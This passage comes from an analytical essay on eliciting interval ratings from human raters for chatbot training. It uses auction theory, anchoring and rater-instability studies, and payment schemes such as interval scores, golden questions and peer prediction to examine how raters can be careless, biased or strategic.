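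That calculation assumes people answer both questions from the same value, and they don't seem to. Cameron and Quiggin, in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that the values behind the first and second answers were highly correlated but "definitely not identical". Treating them as identical could severely distort the results. Herriges and Shogren, in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, investigated whether the first price pulls later answers towards it, which could explain the difference.

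A simple way to model this pull is a weighted average:

value used for the second answer = (1 − g) × original value + g × first number mentioned

where g is the strength of the pull. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves a 6, and g is 0.25. The developer asks her two threshold questions, starting either high or low:

| First question | Reply | Value she then uses | Second question | Reply | Resulting interval |
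|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At least a 9?" | No | 6.75 | "At least a 6.5?" | Yes | 6.5 to 9 |
| "At least a 3?" | Yes | 5.25 | "At least a 5.5?" | No | 3 to 5.5 |

The same rater has given two intervals for the same answer. They don't overlap, and neither contains her original 6. In both cases she had given a correct bound before the second question led her to a wrong interval.

A follow-up may also make a rater suspect that her first reply was wrong. In a price survey, people who are asked a follow-up may wonder why the cost has changed. Similarly, a rater who has entered "7 to 9" and then has to narrow it may conclude that the developer wants her to choose the higher or lower end, and do it without having learned anything.

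### People who have no settled value

University course allocation is a useful test of human bidders because students, like bidders in a combinatorial auction, want bundles. Some business schools use Course Match, a system in which a student gives each course a value from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract points for each pair of courses. Budish and Kessler tested it in a laboratory experiment, which *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) summarises.

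On average, students gave a value for only half of the 25 courses and adjusted about one of the 300 possible pairs. The median student adjusted none. The values students did report were also inaccurate. About 16% of students would have preferred a different schedule, with a median difference in value of 13%. Still, Budish and Kessler concluded that the reports were accurate enough for Course Match to be fairer and more efficient than the previous system, and the Wharton School adopted it. An auction procedure can therefore be worth using even if people make some errors in their reports.

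Soumalias and colleagues propose to correct the mistakes by asking each student to choose between pairs of schedules. In simulations with errors modelled on the experiment, ten such questions raised students' average satisfaction by 7 to 11% and that of the worst-off student by 17 to 29%. Their program inserts each new schedule into an ordered list by comparing it with one near the middle, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Three comparisons are enough to place an eighth schedule among seven, but a mistake in the first could put it in the wrong half of the list.

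Students at least know which courses they are taking and have to live with the result. Moral judgements about strangers may be less settled. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients, and the same six pairs appeared in every session. To stop people from recognising these, the researchers switched the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the details.

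In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. They departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three easy pairs, but 12 to 14% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five people were consistent throughout.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 choices, but models fitted to choices generated by a perfectly consistent rule made the same prediction 89% of the time.

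Slower answers weren't more reliable. On the controversial pairs, people spent an average of 9 to 10 seconds on choices that matched their usual one and 11 to 14 seconds on choices that didn't. This doesn't prove that extra thought is useless, since people take longer over hard cases. Choices were least stable when a person's own priorities put the two patients close together. That is a particular problem for threshold questions, because each halving of an interval tends to move the threshold closer to the rater's own view.

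Instability of this kind is partly random, so averaging can reduce it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) raise a concern about changes that don't average out, suggesting that raters under sustained stress may start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose 20% of judgements come from raters in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47 in favour of comforting answers, however many raters the developer hires, and the reward model learns to score those answers about 0.12 higher. Training the policy can magnify the effect.

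Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they report no data from raters. Most of the evidence about stress comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers. They say what would count against the idea, such as finding no drift within a rater's session. If they are right, intervals alone would not reveal the problem, since a stressed rater could be just as sure of her bounds as a rested one.

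### Three things an interval can mean

Even a careful, consistent rater may give an interval that no amount of thought would narrow. "Between 5 and 9" may reflect a spread over readers, as in the earlier example of the doctor and the worried parent, or qualities that she can't weigh against each other:

| What the rater means | Example | What would narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| She is unsure of her own view | She hasn't checked a claim about dosage | Checking the claim or thinking longer |
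| The answer suits some readers better than others | It is a 9 for a doctor and a 5 for a worried parent | Specifying the reader |
| She can't weigh one quality against another | The answer is accurate but cold, and she sees no common measure for accuracy and kindness | A decision about how much each quality counts |

Only a rater's uncertainty about her own view behaves as the auction procedures require. Suppose she instead rates an answer 5 to 9 because it merits a 5 for worried parents and a 9 for doctors. If the developer asks her to tighten the interval, she can comply only by choosing one kind of reader without saying so. If she thinks of doctors, she might say "8 to 9". But if 90% of users are worried parents and the rest are doctors, the average rating is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4, which is outside the new interval. The midpoint of the original interval, 7, would also have been wrong.

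Philosophers call two options incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a rater can't choose between a cold, accurate answer and a warm, vague one, and the developer then corrects a spelling mistake in the accurate one. If the two had been equally good, she should now prefer the corrected answer. If she still can't choose, they weren't equal. But she might be unsure which is better, so the developer should also give her time and any missing facts. If she still can't choose after that, more questions about the overall score will only lead her to invent a number.

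The question should therefore specify one meaning. To measure uncertainty, a form could ask: "This answer is for an adult with no medical training. If you checked every claim, what are the lowest and highest scores you might give it? Choose them so that you are 90% sure." To measure how scores vary across readers, it should ask for a separate rating for each type of reader. If a rater can't weigh qualities such as accuracy and kindness against each other, it should let her score them separately and leave the overall score blank. The developer then has to decide how much each quality counts, and shouldn't present that decision as a rater's opinion.

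### Making wrong bounds less costly

Auction procedures use hard bounds, which rule out every value outside them, whereas soft bounds only make those values less likely. Suppose 80% of a rater's replies to a threshold question are right, and the developer starts with a 50% probability that answer A is at least a 6. One "yes" raises the probability to 80%. A second, independent reply raises it to 94% if it is "yes" and returns it to 50% if it is "no". Passing 99% takes four "yes" replies in a row, so the developer may need four questions where an auctioneer would ask one.

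The replies must also be independent for this to work. A rater who doesn't know that two drugs interact will overlook the danger every time. Asking another rater helps if the developer has allowed for differences in how the two raters use the scale.

A safety margin is a form of soft bound that takes less work. The developer could prune B only when A's lower bound is at least 1 point above B's upper bound, instead of when the two are equal. By the formula at the start of this section, B can then be better than A only if the two bounds are wrong by more than 1 point in total. In the example, A's lower bound would have to be 7 before the developer could prune B. A larger margin leaves more answers to compare and so requires more questions. The margin should be widest for subjects where a mistake could injure someone.

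Repeating some items shows how large these margins should be. Making 10% of a project's ratings repeats raises its cost by about 10%. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation (2024)* concludes that the benefit of choosing questions actively depends on how much people's preferences and answers vary. It would make sense to measure that variation before building an elaborate system for choosing questions.

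Varying the starting point requires no extra questions. Half the raters can start with a high threshold and half with a low one, so that the biases roughly cancel on average. But each interval is still biased, and the groups need to be large enough to compare. Letting raters give their own interval before the developer mentions any number avoids the problem at that stage, although it may return with the first follow-up question.

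Raters also need a way to withdraw a bound. To allow this, the developer must keep every reply, not just the tightest bounds, and every eliminated answer. When a rater withdraws a bound, the developer must recalculate the results and restore any answer that the bound had eliminated. The drawback is that the developer may have to reopen questions that seemed settled.

A "go back" button shown right after each reply probably won't be enough. Participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues had one and used it in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs. It would be better to offer a withdrawal when two replies conflict. If a rater puts A above B in her intervals but prefers B in a direct comparison, the form can show her both replies and ask which one she wants to change.

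### Checks a project can run

Measuring coverage is harder for ratings than for trivia questions because ratings have no answer key. One solution is to have the same rater judge the answer again a few weeks later, after checking every claim and without seeing her earlier interval. Suppose raters say they are 90% sure of their intervals, and the later rating falls inside 130 of 200. Coverage is then 65%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Some of the misses will come from noise in the later rating, so averaging two or three later ratings gives a fairer test.

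The margin of error is larger if a few people supply all the ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for this:

effective number = actual number ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of ratings in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ten raters judge 20 answers each and ρ is 0.1, the 200 ratings provide only as much information as 69 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 11 points.

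A rater can improve coverage just by entering "0 to 10" every time, so the developer should report the average interval width next to it. The developer should also break down both figures by rater and by subject, because an overall coverage of 85% could combine 95% on recipes with 50% on medicine.

The most direct test of the auction analogy is to compare intervals before and after raters tighten them. If 80% of the original intervals contain the later, carefully checked rating but only 55% of the tightened ones do, the extra questions are producing false precision. If the midpoints don't move closer to the checked ratings, the raters are narrowing their intervals without becoming more accurate, and the developer should stop asking them to tighten.

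The developer can test for anchoring by assigning the first threshold at random and comparing the final intervals. Without anchoring, their midpoints should average about the same whatever the first threshold was. Suppose instead they average 5.6 when the first threshold is 3 and 6.8 when it is 9. Raising the first threshold by 6 points has then raised the average midpoint by 1.2 points, or 0.2 per point.

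The developer should test for drift in a similar way, by placing the same sample answers at random positions in different raters' sessions and plotting the average midpoint and width against time on task. A steady fall in the midpoint suggests that raters grow harsher as they work, and a fall in width without better coverage suggests that they are getting careless. An answer may also look better after poor ones, so the developer should vary the order of the neighbouring answers.

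If every rater works under the same stressful conditions, a repeat rating could agree with the original and still be biased. The developer should therefore have rested raters, or people from another contractor, do some of the repeats and compare their midpoints with the original ones, especially on prompts about distress.

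## What gives raters reason to report good intervals

A bidder has reason to give careful bounds because it bears the consequences, whereas a rater usually loses nothing by misjudging a chatbot's answer. Auction designers have also devised payments and rules that reward honesty, and a developer would need some substitute for them.

### Why honesty pays in an auction

iMLCA's payment rule is the standard one, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves and usually shortened to VCG:

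payment by bidder i = the most the others could get without i − what the others get with i

Suppose bidder 1 would pay 10 for items A and B together and nothing for either alone. Bidder 2 would pay 6 for A, and bidder 3 would pay 7 for B. The best allocation gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for a total of 13. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would take the pair, and the others would get a total of 10. With bidder 2 present they get 7, so bidder 2 pays 10 − 7 = 3 and makes a profit of 6 − 3 = 3.

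Bidder 2's report affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If it claims A is worth 20, it still pays 3. If it claims 2, bidder 1 wins the pair and bidder 2 loses its profit. If A really were worth only 2 to bidder 2, claiming 6 would win the item at a loss of 1. Under this rule, a bidder's profit is the total value of the allocation minus a figure the bidder can't influence, so the bidder does best by helping the auctioneer find the best allocation.

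Activity rules such as ICE's limit what a bidder can win later if it refuses to tighten its bounds, but a rater who refuses has no future winnings to lose.

### What intervals add to a bidder's options

VCG payments lose some of their force when the auctioneer knows only bounds. iMLCA is not strategyproof, meaning that a bidder can sometimes gain by misreporting. Lubin and colleagues note that the same is true of its predecessor with exact values and of the auctions that governments use to sell spectrum, but intervals create one new opportunity. Because iMLCA calculates payments from lower bounds, a bidder's profit is

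own true value for the bundle it wins + the others' lower bounds on what they win − the others' lower bounds on what they would win without this bidder

A bidder therefore gains if its rivals tighten their bounds on the bundles they win, or leave their bounds loose on the bundles they would have won if that bidder had been absent. This is why bidder 1 paid 0.5 instead of 1.5 in the earlier two-item example.

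iMLCA closes the first route by making everyone tighten the bounds on winning bundles almost completely. In the simulations, the final lower bounds on those bundles were at most 0.1% below the true values on average. It does nothing so direct about the second. Lubin and colleagues argue that a bidder could hardly arrange for its rivals to stay vague about particular bundles, which is plausible but isn't a proof.

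They do prove that a bidder does best by reporting honestly when its rivals are honest, under three assumptions. The bidder must not be able to influence the value its rivals would report for the bundles they would win in its absence, the lower bounds on winning bundles must equal the true values, and honest bidding must lead to the best allocation. The last assumption failed in the 98-item auctions.

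They also tested dishonest widths by having one simulated bidder give exact values, the usual intervals, intervals about twice as wide, or intervals running from zero to an enormous number, while the others behaved as usual. The choice made no statistically significant difference to that bidder's profit in any type of auction. Six of the seven kinds of bidder tested earned the lowest average profit with the widest intervals, although those differences could easily be due to chance.

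This is fairly good evidence that one bidder can't profit from vagueness alone. However, the bidder's true value always lay inside its interval, so the experiments didn't test a bidder that misreports its value and also chooses a convenient width. They also didn't test several bidders becoming vague together. That second gap matters more for ratings, because every rater on a fixed fee has the same reason to be vague.

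### Coarse answers with a price attached

Kress and Boutilier designed single-item auctions in which each bidder has a best strategy whatever the others do, even though bidders never state an exact value. In one, each bidder picks from a short list of prices, such as 20, 40 and 60. The bidder with the highest pick wins and pays the second-highest pick. If several bidders tie for the highest, the auctioneer chooses one of them at random and offers the item at the tied price, which the bidder can refuse.

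A bidder who values the item at 50 should pick 60, the lowest listed price that is at least its value. If the next-highest pick is 40, the bidder wins at 40 and gains 10. If another bidder also picks 60, the first bidder can turn down the offer. Without this right to refuse, the best pick would depend on guesses about the other bidders.

Kress and Boutilier then looked at auctions that proceed in rounds and drop anyone who can no longer win. They proved that, under a few natural conditions, such an auction can keep a best strategy of this kind only if waiting never gets a bidder a lower price. Bidders then need only two replies, to stay in or to drop out, except perhaps in the last round.

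The auction thus becomes a series of threshold questions, much like the ones Regan and Boutilier use to learn rewards. But a rater who says yes to "Is this at least a 7?" commits herself to nothing, whereas a bidder who says yes to "Would you pay 40?" may have to pay that amount.

### A rater with nothing at stake

Suppose a developer pays $1 per rating. A rater who spends five minutes checking each answer earns $12 an hour, and one who spends a minute earns $60. Entering "0 to 10" takes a few seconds, requires no reading and is never wrong. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a worker on a rating platform who complained about people trying to "cheat and scam the system".

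They describe effort by adding a number θ, between 0 and 1, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(θ × (r(A) − r(B)))

If A is 3 points better, a fully committed rater (θ = 1) chooses it 95% of the time. At θ = 0.5 this falls to 82%, and at θ = 0 she chooses at random. In the data, a careless rater looks like someone who thinks good and bad answers are nearly the same. Intervals would make some carelessness easier to see, because a long run of "0 to 10" stands out. But a lazy rater who knows this can enter "6 to 8" every time instead.

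### A rater who wants to influence the chatbot

A rater with strong views has the opposite problem of caring too much about the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which one rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6. The average is 5. If she reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wants. The median is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so exaggerating doesn't help her.

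Intervals give her subtler ways to move the result. Suppose her honest interval is 2 to 4, the other two raters' are both 5 to 7, and the developer averages the midpoints, weighting each by 1/width² because narrow intervals seem more reliable. The result is again 5. If she narrows her interval to 2.5 to 3.5, its weight quadruples and the average falls to 4. She has moved the result as far as she did by reporting 0, but her midpoint is still honest and she has misreported only her confidence.

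A rater can also gain by reporting intervals that are too wide. In the earlier minimax regret example, answer A was rated 6–9 and answer B 5–8, so the developer chose A. A rater who wants B to win can widen A's interval to 5–9 and B's to 5–10. Choosing A could now lose the developer 10 − 5 = 5 points, and choosing B only 9 − 5 = 4, so the developer chooses B. If her true scores are inside the original intervals, they are also inside the wider ones, so she would still pass a coverage check.

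Taking the median of the lower bounds and the median of the upper bounds would block some of this. In the three-rater example the medians are 5 and 7, and she can't move either by reporting lower or narrower bounds. But Conitzer and colleagues' guarantee assumes that she only wants the median to be close to her own rating. It fails if she wants one answer to beat another:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Her rating | Median |
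|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, honest | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer B, honest | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Answer A, exaggerated | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

One rater prefers B, but A wins if she is honest. If she gives A a 0, its median falls to 4, and B wins with a median of 5.

The median has another drawback. If she gave the answer a 0 because it recommends a fatal dose, and the other two missed this, taking the median would discard the only correct rating.

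### What strategyproof training costs

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who lie to influence the final policy. They show that such raters can manipulate two recent methods for learning from raters with different preferences. In one of their examples, put in terms of chatbots, one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The total benefit to the two raters is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so A should win. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, the reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. B then wins, which raises her benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to 0.

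Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater can do much worse damage, making the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care about a quality that matters to nobody.

Removing every incentive to lie also limits the benefit a method can guarantee. With k raters, any fully strategyproof method provably achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the greatest possible benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

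They get around this by accepting a small incentive to lie. The method fits a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons and calculates a range of plausible weights for every feature of an answer. It takes the median across raters for each feature and chooses the policy with the best worst case over those ranges. So it also works from bounds, although it calculates them instead of asking raters for them. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

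The guarantee assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently, and that each rater's comparisons cover everything a policy might do. The second assumption fails for a chatbot if, for example, adding warnings always makes its answers longer. I expect few chatbot projects to meet these conditions, but the result does support using medians where one rater might try to dominate.

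### A score that penalises width and error

For raters with nothing at stake, the developer can create a stake by paying for accuracy. Statisticians use the interval score for this. If the rater gives an interval from l to u and the outcome is x, then:

cost = (u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which x falls outside the interval

The second part is zero if x is inside. The developer chooses α, the share of outcomes that should fall outside. With α = 0.2 the rater is aiming for 80% coverage, and each point of error costs 10. The costs for three intervals are:

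| Interval | Outcome 7 | Outcome 6.5 | Outcome 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6.9 to 7.1 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 19.2 |

A rater who answers "0 to 10" is now penalized for the interval's width, while one who gives too narrow an interval risks a penalty for missing the outcome. Suppose she considers raising her lower bound by a tenth of a point. The narrower width reduces her total penalty by 0.1 for certain, but the higher bound adds 1 if the outcome falls below it. These effects balance when she thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the bound. The same reasoning applies to the upper bound, so she minimizes her expected penalty by honestly reporting the interval that she thinks leaves a 10% chance on each side.

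The score also rewards effort. If her uncertainty follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best interval has an expected penalty of about 3.5σ. Suppose that checking a claim about dosage reduces σ from 2 points to 1, which lowers her expected penalty from about 7 points to 3.5. If the check takes five minutes and her time is worth $18 an hour, it must earn her at least $1.50, so the developer must pay at least 43 cents for each point of penalty she avoids.

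Scoring an interval this way requires an outcome to compare it with. A weather forecast can be checked against the next day's temperature, but there is no later event that would confirm an answer deserved a 7. The developer therefore has to score intervals against another judgement, and each available choice can reward the wrong behaviour.

### Scoring against experts

The most obvious benchmark is a set of answers that experts have already rated, mixed in with ordinary work. These are often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the task. They suggest using the pairs of chatbot answers on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model agreed with human raters on over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

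The study tested golden questions with 90 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, and compared them with questions that contained an instruction, such as "Please select the first option". People who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining work than people who missed one, and this gap was larger than the one for the instruction questions. This shows that golden questions are better at identifying careful raters, but not that paying for correct answers makes people more careful.

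Under a pass-or-fail bonus, a rater who expects to pass comfortably can reduce her effort until she is close to the pass mark, where the test is least reliable. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, as a result, the unpredictability of the test falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by about 58%. If raters didn't adjust their effort to the test, the unpredictability would fall exponentially.

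Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, find that paying in proportion to measured quality does better. They compare what the developer gains under each kind of contract with what it would gain if it could observe quality directly. With proportional pay, the shortfall is on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so going from 25 checks to 100 reduces it by about 75%. They prove that no contract can improve on this rate. The interval score suits proportional pay because it is already a number.

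Golden questions with certain answers are a poor test of intervals, though. On an obviously excellent answer, "9 to 10" is always right, so a rater whose bonus depends only on such questions will learn to give narrow intervals everywhere, even where she should be unsure. To reward intervals that reflect raters' real uncertainty, the developer has to include answers that are hard to rate and have experts check them fully. Even then, the bonus pays raters to predict the experts' ratings. That is fine for a dosage, but on a question of tone it may pay them to hide a legitimate difference of opinion.

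### Scoring against the rater's own later answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether raters' preferences are consistent with their own earlier answers rather than with experts' answers, because people can disagree with experts without being careless. If an attentive rater gives her usual answer to a comparison 90% of the time, two of her answers to it will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, against 50% for someone flipping a coin.

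This works as a check but would be a bad basis for an interval bonus, because the rater would control both the interval and the outcome. If she enters "7 to 7" today and 7 next month, she incurs no penalty, whatever the answer contains. A rater who always prefers the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent. A rater who discovers a mistake between the two ratings would lose money by correcting it.

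### Scoring against other raters

The developer can get a second rater's judgement on any item, but paying raters simply for agreeing penalizes whoever knows most. Suppose a pharmacist thinks an answer deserves a 2 because it contains a dangerous error, but she expects other raters to miss the error and give an 8. If the developer scores her interval against their 8 with α = 0.2, her penalty is 2 + 10 × 5 = 52 for "1 to 3" and only 2 for "7 to 9". Raters could also avoid any penalty by agreeing to enter exactly 5 every time.

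Peer prediction tries to avoid this by paying raters for information instead of plain agreement. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, which applies the idea to language models, shows one way to do it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores an answer by how much it helps a judge predict someone else's answer:

score = ln P(the other answer, given this one) − ln P(the other answer)

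If seeing the first answer raises the judge's probability for the second from 50% to 80%, the score is ln 1.6, or about 0.47. An answer that gives the judge no useful information scores zero.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a payment for pairwise comparisons that combines a bonus with a penalty. It assumes that if A is better than B, a third answer C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose C beats B 70% of the time and beats A 40% of the time. A rater who says A is better than B gets a bonus of 1 if a second rater prefers C to B, and a penalty of 1 if a third rater prefers C to A. If she prefers A and says so, she expects to earn 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If she lies and says B is better, she expects −0.3. Raters who all pressed the same button would get both the bonus and the penalty every time, and so earn nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that a rater does best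 by being honest when the others are honest, and that raters earn more when all are honest than under any other strategy they could all use.

Most such guarantees concern average scores, which isn't enough if pay isn't proportional to the score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rater may prefer a lie with a lower average score if, for example, only scores above a cut-off earn a bonus. Zhang and colleagues want honesty to be at least as likely as lying to exceed any given cut-off, and they found no existing method that naturally achieved this without strong assumptions. Their own method does so for answers with two possible values, so it might suit threshold questions.

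*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends this stronger guarantee to rankings. Its method pays a rater according to how many pairs they put in the same order as one randomly chosen peer. If one ranks three answers A, B, C and the other A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, for a score of (2 − 1)/3. The guarantee holds for a broad class of models of how people form rankings. Yu tested the method on simulated data and on people's rankings of sushi, where it was the most sensitive of the methods compared. But a developer who ranked answers by the midpoints of raters' intervals and paid for agreement would give raters no reason to report honest widths.

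Experiments with real participants are less encouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a Mechanical Turk experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game and could see what each outcome would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. People with no incentive to be honest gave more truthful answers. Chen and colleagues' payment makes honesty the best-paid strategy, which should help, but only if raters understand this.

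Two raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot and copy its verdict will also agree almost perfectly without doing the work. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to score people's answers conditional on an outside source, such as a language model's output. Raters then get credit for agreement that the model's output doesn't explain.

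### How to pay each kind of rater

For raters with no stake in the result, I would combine a fixed fee for reading time with a bonus based on the interval score. The developer should choose the items to score at random from ordinary work, keep that choice hidden, and have experts check them fully. If it scores one rating in ten, it has to pay ten times as much per point to give the same incentive, or $4.30 in the dosage example. The bonus for a scored item would be

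$4.30 × (10 − cost)

A rater who checks carefully would average about $28 per scored item, or $2.80 per rating. One who reports her uncertainty honestly but doesn't check would average about $1.30 per rating, and one who always enters "0 to 10" would get nothing. This payment scheme is expensive, so it makes sense for medical or legal answers but not for catching spelling mistakes, where a fixed fee and a few golden questions are probably enough.

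A developer can't easily fine a rater, so the bonus can't go below zero. If that floor applies to each item separately, a bad miss loses the rater no more bonus than answering "0 to 10", which makes it tempting to gamble on very narrow intervals. Averaging the penalty over 30 or more scored items before calculating the bonus mostly removes this problem.

The developer should pay raters separately for follow-up questions, based on the time a follow-up usually takes. Raters will start with wide intervals to get more follow-ups if the payment is worth more than their time, and with narrow intervals to avoid follow-ups if they are paid nothing for them. The developer should also score both the original interval and the tightened one.

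A few dollars won't change the behaviour of someone who cares deeply about what a chatbot says on abortion or immigration, and scoring her against experts would pay her to hide the values that the developer wants to learn. She should get a flat fee, and the developer should limit her influence instead:

- Assign answers to raters at random, and hide other people's ratings.
- Use the medians of the lower and upper bounds, with no extra weight for narrow intervals.
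- Where possible, show each rater only one of two competing answers, so that she can't push one down to help the other. This makes it harder to correct for strict and generous raters, so the form needs shared sample answers.

Raters should report factual errors separately, because if only one rater notices a fatal dose, the median would reflect the ratings of those who missed it. The form could let any rater flag a specific claim, and the developer could pay a bonus when an expert confirms that the claim is wrong.
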